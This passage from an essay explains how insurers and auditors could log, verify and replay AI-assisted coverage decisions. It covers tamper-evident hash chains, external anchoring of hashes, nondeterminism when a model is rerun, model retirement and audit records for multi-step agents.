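Suppose the physiotherapist signed the mistaken draft, which says the patient walked 50 metres unaided when the patient actually used a frame. The insurer's LLM reads the note on page 212, repeats the claim and cites the page. The link opens, the page supports the sentence, and a removal test might confirm that the model relied on it. No check within the insurer's own file would reveal that its LLM had accurately cited another model's mistake.

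More documents may not help, because the clinic's discharge letter and its request for further therapy might both repeat the 50 metres. An insurer's system could then count three sources in agreement when all three came from one draft. A Medicare auditor has the same problem with a diagnosis that a scribe added and a doctor signed. A system that ranks a provider's letter far above a phone call, like the prototype Lieberthal and colleagues tested, would also discount the daughter's account, the only independent evidence in the file. Insurers should give the most weight only to statements that a clinician typed or demonstrably checked.

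One company's software may eventually produce both the note and the claim. In June 2026, Abridge announced an expansion from notes into real-time claims (Pennic, 2026, *Abridge Unveils AI-Native Clinician Intelligence Platform with Enterprise-Wide Northwestern Medicine Rollout*). Claims could become easier to trace back to the conversation, because a single system could store the link. But errors could also be harder to notice, since nobody outside that system would read the conversation.

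Unlike a later auditor, the insurer in the rehabilitation case decides within days of the physiotherapy session, when a clinic that keeps audio for a month still has the recording. Before ending coverage based on an AI-drafted sentence, the insurer should ask the clinic to check that sentence against the audio and to keep the relevant segment until the appeal deadline passes.

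## Tamper-evident logs and the limits of replaying a model

An auditor who receives the clinic's recording and the insurer's drafts still has to trust that nobody altered them after the dispute began. A tamper-evident log makes some alterations visible. The auditor may also want to replay the request to see whether the model writes "walked 50 m unaided" again.

### From choosing a model to monitoring it

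Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that begins when a company chooses a model, whereas many logs begin when someone uses the system. The trail records people's decisions alongside the technical events.

| Stage | Technical entries | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model | Name, version, source, licence limits | Who owns the project and who authorised it |
| Adapting and testing | Training data version, prompt templates, test results | Approval of the data; release for a stated purpose |
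| Deployment | Version that went live, changed settings, rollbacks | Approval for certain clinics; waiver of a standard check |
| Monitoring | Requests, responses, triggered guardrails, incidents | Whether to patch, suspend or roll back |

The design has three types of decision entry. An approval authorises something, a risk waiver permits a departure from the usual controls, and an attestation is a statement, for example that the company had the right to use its training data. Each records the person responsible, the reasons and any conditions. Without these entries, an auditor might see that version 4.2 replaced version 4.1 in July but not that a manager had waived a safety test to meet a deadline.

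The software has three parts. Emitters, small pieces of code attached to existing programs, send an entry when something happens. An append-only store accepts new entries and makes changes to old ones detectable. An auditor interface lets an investigator filter entries by model or deployment, check the log's integrity and export part of it. Ojewale and colleagues released a small Python library that implements a version of this design, including a command-line tool for managers to enter approvals.

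They describe the overhead as modest but publish no measurements. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured a comparable system. Recording an event typically took 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. An LLM usually takes seconds to answer, so users wouldn't notice the difference.

An investigator could use the log to answer most of the questions in Ojewale and colleagues' hospital scenario, in which a note-drafting assistant called NoteAssist may have contributed to delayed follow-ups.

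| Investigators' question | Where to look in the log |
|---|---|
| Which version drafted the affected notes? | Deployment and rollout entries for the visit dates |
| Did anyone change the follow-up prompt before the delays began? | Configuration changes |
| Did the vendor test for missing follow-ups? | Test results at sign-off |
| Who let more clinicians use it, and on what conditions? | Approvals and waivers |
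| How often did clinicians accept drafts almost unedited? | No named event type covers this |
| Did NoteAssist cause the delays? | The log can't settle this |

The gap on edits is surprising because the scenario raises that question. Ojewale and colleagues want the log to link outputs to later decisions, but when they return to the scenario, they mention only whether clinicians were required to review drafts. A hospital should add a log entry at signing, recording how much of the draft the clinician changed.

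Suppose someone shortened the follow-up prompt on 4 May and the delays began that week. The prompt change is a strong lead on the cause, but the laboratory may have switched computer systems in the same week. Investigators would have to compare the notes with the test results from before and after the prompt change.

### A chain of three entries

A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, the function in Ojewale and colleagues' library, produces 64 characters whether the text is a single word or a 400-page record. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. The function is designed to make it impractical to find a second text with the same hash.

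In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers its own content and the previous entry's hash. The insurer's log for the rehabilitation case might look like this, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:05, model saved "walked 50 m with frame" | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:20, reviewer deleted "with frame" | 7c1e | b409 |
| 3 | 10:31, reviewer ended coverage | b409 | 2fa6 |

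After the appeal arrives, someone at the insurer changes entry 2 to "reviewer made no changes". An auditor checks the log by recalculating every hash from the beginning.

| What the insider changed | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| The text of entry 2 | The text now gives e583, but the log has b409 |
| The text and own hash of entry 2 | Entry 2 matches, but entry 3 still has b409 as the previous hash |
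| The text and own hash of entry 2, and both hashes in entry 3 | Everything matches |

The last row shows the weakness of a chain that one party controls. The hashing method is public, so an insider with full access can alter an entry and recalculate every hash from that point onward. A computer can do this for millions of entries in minutes.

The insider can also delete entry 3. A chain that ends earlier still passes replay, although Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has truncated the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by editing and deleting entries at ten places in a synthetic log. A plain chain exposed the change at nine of them and missed it at the final entry. It also never exposed a forked log, in which the operator keeps two versions with the same beginning and shows each to a different auditor.

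### Giving the latest hash to an outsider

If an outsider had received the hash 2fa6 before the appeal, the insider could not rebuild the chain unnoticed, because the rebuilt chain would end in a different hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, relies on an outside copy of the latest hash to expose a complete rewrite.

The outsider could be a timestamp authority, which signs the hash together with the time, or a transparency log, a public append-only list like those that already protect website certificates. These lists combine hashes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one hash covers every entry. To prove that an entry is one of 1,000, the keeper supplies only about ten hashes. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof.

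Bindschaedler and colleagues prefer a public blockchain because it doesn't require disputing parties to agree beforehand on whom to trust. They estimate that recording 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. They concede that a timestamp authority or transparency log may be simpler and cheaper if the parties have agreed on one. Insurance regulators could choose one for all parties, so health insurers have little need for a blockchain.

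An insurer could also print the latest hash on every denial letter at almost no cost. The patient can ignore it, but a lawyer could use it years later to check that the entries made before the letter are unchanged.

To restore an altered entry, the auditor needs a full copy of the log from a separate custodian, ideally a copy that the insurer's administrators can't alter. If the insurer sends out its latest hash at midnight, an insider has until then to rewrite the day's entries. The outside timestamp proves that entry 2 existed by midnight, but not that anyone wrote it at 10:20.

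### False and missing entries

A tamper-evident log protects false entries as well as true ones. If the reviewer ticks "source page checked" without opening page 212, the log will preserve that false statement. Bindschaedler and colleagues also warn that once an attacker takes over the computer that writes the log, new entries can't be trusted.

The design does not aim for a complete record, because a recorder can't log an action that bypasses it, such as a reviewer's question to a chatbot on a private phone. Numbering the entries reveals some deletions but not events that were never logged.

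Auditors can look for missing events by comparing the log with records that other people keep. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page describes a usage report, broken down by model, that customers can export. If the supplier counted 12,000 requests in March and the insurer logged 11,400, the insurer has 600 requests to explain. Every denial in the claims system should also have a matching summary and signature in the log. Neither check would detect use of the private phone.

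*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) makes such comparisons part of its design. Users, AI agents and outside services each record their own actions, and a shared identifier links the records. If the clinic's server recorded sending 400 pages and the insurer's system recorded receiving 380, an auditor would know to start with that transfer. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude.

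### Why the same request gives different answers

An auditor who reruns a model with the exact input and settings may not get the recorded output again. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random choice of words, but the answers may still vary.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of this remaining variation to rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. An LLM does billions of such additions. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in the results can change which one the model picks, and that word affects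 everything the model writes afterwards.

The lab asked one model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, but the same kind of variation could change whether a model describes a patient as walking "with a frame" or "unaided".

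Stored calculations can also make a replay produce a different output. When a request begins with text the server has recently processed, the server often reuses the earlier results to save time. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this on 80 tasks with several steps each, sending one request at a time. With reuse switched off, repeated runs matched in every token. For one small model, reused and fresh calculations led to different outputs in 37% of tasks, and in 82% after the researchers compressed the model to save memory. The stored results aren't part of the request, so a log of the prompt and settings wouldn't include them.

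The most relevant measurements for regulated work come from Suzuki (2026), *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*. Suzuki gave seven commercial models public FDA documents on blood glucose meters and asked whether each device met a requirement. The models had to answer with a label, such as "Satisfied", and quote their evidence. Suzuki accessed each model through two routes (for Claude, Anthropic's own API and Amazon Bedrock) and sent each of 70 requests, unchanged, five times a day on two days. The table shows how many of the 70 requests gave different results within one day.

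| Model and route | Label changed | Cited passages changed | Any text changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure | 18 | 25 | 70 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Suzuki's own server | 0 | 0 | 0 |

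For one device, Claude Opus 5.5 returned "Satisfied" in one run, "Not satisfied" in another and "Cannot determine" in the other three. The cited passages generally changed more often than the labels, so a company that tested only its final decisions would underestimate the variation in its evidence.

The figures don't measure accuracy or isolate the effect of rounding. Eight of the 14 combinations of model and route rejected a temperature setting of zero, so their output was still chosen partly at random. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, so customers have less control than before. Five runs is also a small sample. A request whose answer has a 45% chance of changing on each run would still give five matching answers about 5% of the time.

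### What exact repetition costs

Engineers can make an LLM repeat itself exactly by fixing the order in which it adds numbers, regardless of batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab used this method, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, generating 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds with the method and 26 seconds without it. Suzuki measured a slowdown of 18%. *LLM-42* reports a case in which the whole server's output fell by 56% when one of 11 requests needed exact repetition.

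*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that gives the protected request a fixed-size slot, so changes in the other requests don't affect its calculation. In the researchers' PyTorch tests, it took less than 1% longer than ordinary batching. The guarantee applies only while the hardware, software and batch size stay the same.

Suzuki's system repeated every step exactly for 776 assessments, from reading scanned pages to quoting evidence. A second machine with the same type of graphics processor also gave identical results. A different type of processor changed 34 of the 776 labels, so a company that wants to repeat its results also has to record the hardware. Nobody outside Suzuki's company has reproduced the system.

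An insurer can apply these methods itself only if it runs its own model, and an 18% slowdown matters little for summaries that staff read the next day. The main benefit is in testing changes. If the insurer rewrites a prompt and reruns last year's denials on an exactly repeatable system, every difference in the output comes from the new prompt. An exactly repeatable summary can still be wrong, and the determinism rule in the draft Annex 22 for drug makers has the same limit.

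When a model's output varies between runs, an auditor can still learn from replaying a request many times. Suppose the auditor reruns the rehabilitation request 100 times. If "unaided" appears in 30 summaries, the logged output is plausible, and the insurer should check other patients' summaries for the same error. If it never appears, the model probably writes it in fewer than about 3% of runs (0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 5%), and the auditor should look for a later edit, a different prompt or a false log entry. The word's absence from the replays wouldn't prove tampering, because an insurer with 100,000 summaries a year would see an error with a 1% chance about 1,000 times.

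### Updated and retired models

Repeated runs are useful only if the auditor can still reach the same model. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that suppliers may change a model's version without changing its name. Simpson and colleagues saw results improve after such a change within a month. In Suzuki's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same labels all day, but one or two labels, depending on the route, had changed by the second day. An insurer could watch for such changes by running a fixed set of old cases every week, several times each, and logging the results.

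Suppliers also withdraw models openly. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, after which requests to the old model fail. OpenAI announced its July 2026 shutdowns in an email, which was copied to its developer forum under the title *Deprecation notice*. Private DevOps, a vendor's blog, reports the shutdown date for GPT-5.

| Model | Date in the version name | Withdrawal from the supplier's own API | Time between |
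|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 months |
| GPT-4o search preview | March 2025 | July 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Due 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months |

Disputes last much longer. Lokken lost coverage in 2022, and his estate's case is unlikely to reach trial before 2028. In 2025 CMS was still auditing Medicare Advantage payments for 2018. If the rehabilitation insurer had used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in March 2026, an auditor arriving that December could no longer replay the request through Anthropic's API. Some cloud companies keep models longer, but Suzuki's test of Claude Haiku 4.5 shows that the same model can behave differently when accessed through another route.

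The insurer has to save the original output because it can't count on producing it again. A company that runs an open-weight model can archive the model and its software, though it will also need the right hardware to rerun them. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights and hopes to make past models available again. Suppliers should go further and offer courts and regulators supervised reruns on retired models, for a fee. A rerun may be the only way to test the insurer's account in the few cases that would need one.

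### Agents that take many steps

An AI agent might download a patient's record, search it, ask another agent to look up the benefit rules and write the decision into the claims system. A log of its final answer would leave out most of what happened. Bindschaedler and colleagues record eight things for each action, which for the last step might be:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended action | End coverage on 15 March |
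| Policy check | "Denials need a physician", version 7: sent to a person |
| Human approval | The physician's name, the text on the screen and the time |
| Execution | The exact command sent to the claims system |
| Effect | Coverage changed from "active" to "ended" |
| Sources and setting | Hashes of the pages used; the live system, not a test copy |
| Software | Versions of the agent and its tools |
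| Delegation | Which agent requested the action, and with what authority |

The intended action and the executed command need separate fields because software between them can introduce an error, such as turning 15 March into 5 March. The result needs checking too. *Same Patient, Different Order* describes an agent that stored the same blood pressure, 118/77, in three different ways on three runs. On one run, it entered 118, the upper value, under the code for the lower value.

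Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a synthetic incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the safety check on a harmful action. A text search returned 79 entries, of which one was relevant, while a search by field returned only that entry. They designed both the incident and the searches, so the gain may be smaller in real investigations.

Replaying a whole agent run is harder than replaying one request. The claims database will have changed since the original run, and one different word in an early step can lead the agent to call a different tool. The company should store what each tool returned, so that an auditor can rerun a single step from its recorded starting point. The auditor must also keep the rerun away from live systems, because it could repeat a real action, such as ending a patient's coverage.

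Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's written reasoning out of the log because it varies between suppliers, it may contain private information, and contracts sometimes forbid logging it. Kühlewind and Birkholz would allow logging it where the model exposes it, which is the better choice for insurers whose contracts permit it.

Several groups have proposed standard formats through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, specifies records linked by SHA-256 hashes, with optional signatures. *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) adds a package of evidence for regulators. Stone (2026), in *AIVS*, describes an archive that contains the log, a signature and a script for checking them. An auditor should check the archive with independent software, because a dishonest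 company could supply a script that always reports success.

These are individual drafts, which anyone can submit and which expire after six months unless renewed. None is an IETF standard. A general format would also need additions for healthcare, such as the claim number and the page of the medical record. Ojewale and colleagues allow for this with a small common core that each sector can extend. Companies can start with any structured format they can export, since converting records later is much easier than recreating missing ones.

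### Storage, patient data and legal exposure

Storing the logs costs little. An insurer with a million reviews a year and 50 events in each would need about 26 gigabytes for log entries of 512 bytes. The text of a 400-page record takes roughly one megabyte, so a million prompts of that size would add a terabyte. Agents can multiply this because they often resend the whole growing file at every step. The insurer can avoid most of the duplication by storing each passage once and referring to it by its hash.

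Patient data is a bigger problem, because nobody can remove an entry from a hash chain without breaking it. *aiAuthZ* stores hashes in the entries and encrypts the sensitive text separately. The operator can erase the encrypted text when its retention period ends, and the chain still passes every check. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an insurer can open three of 1,000 events for an auditor without revealing the rest. But if a court orders the insurer to hand over the key for a whole batch, the court can open everything in that batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR.

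Hashes can also reveal short, predictable text. If an entry contains the hash of a diagnosis code, anyone with the log can use a computer to hash every code in the official list and find the match in less than a second. Adding a secret random value to the text before hashing prevents this. The rest of the entry can still be revealing, for example if it shows that a patient's file went to a cancer specialist on a certain date. Logs of how reviewers work can also become a tool for monitoring staff, so Ojewale and colleagues want access to the log to be limited and itself logged.

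Companies may also worry that a detailed log will help the other side in court. It can, for example by showing that an insurer's reviewers approved every summary in ten seconds. But records can also help the insurer. UnitedHealth is relying on its own review form to dispute an allegation in the Lokken case, and an insurer with a complete log could answer many such claims quickly.

Companies that log carefully create evidence against themselves that careless competitors don't have, so voluntary logging will probably be weakest at the companies with the most to hide. Regulators should require insurers to log every AI-assisted denial, keep the original output and sources until the dispute period ends, and send the latest hash to an outside party every day.
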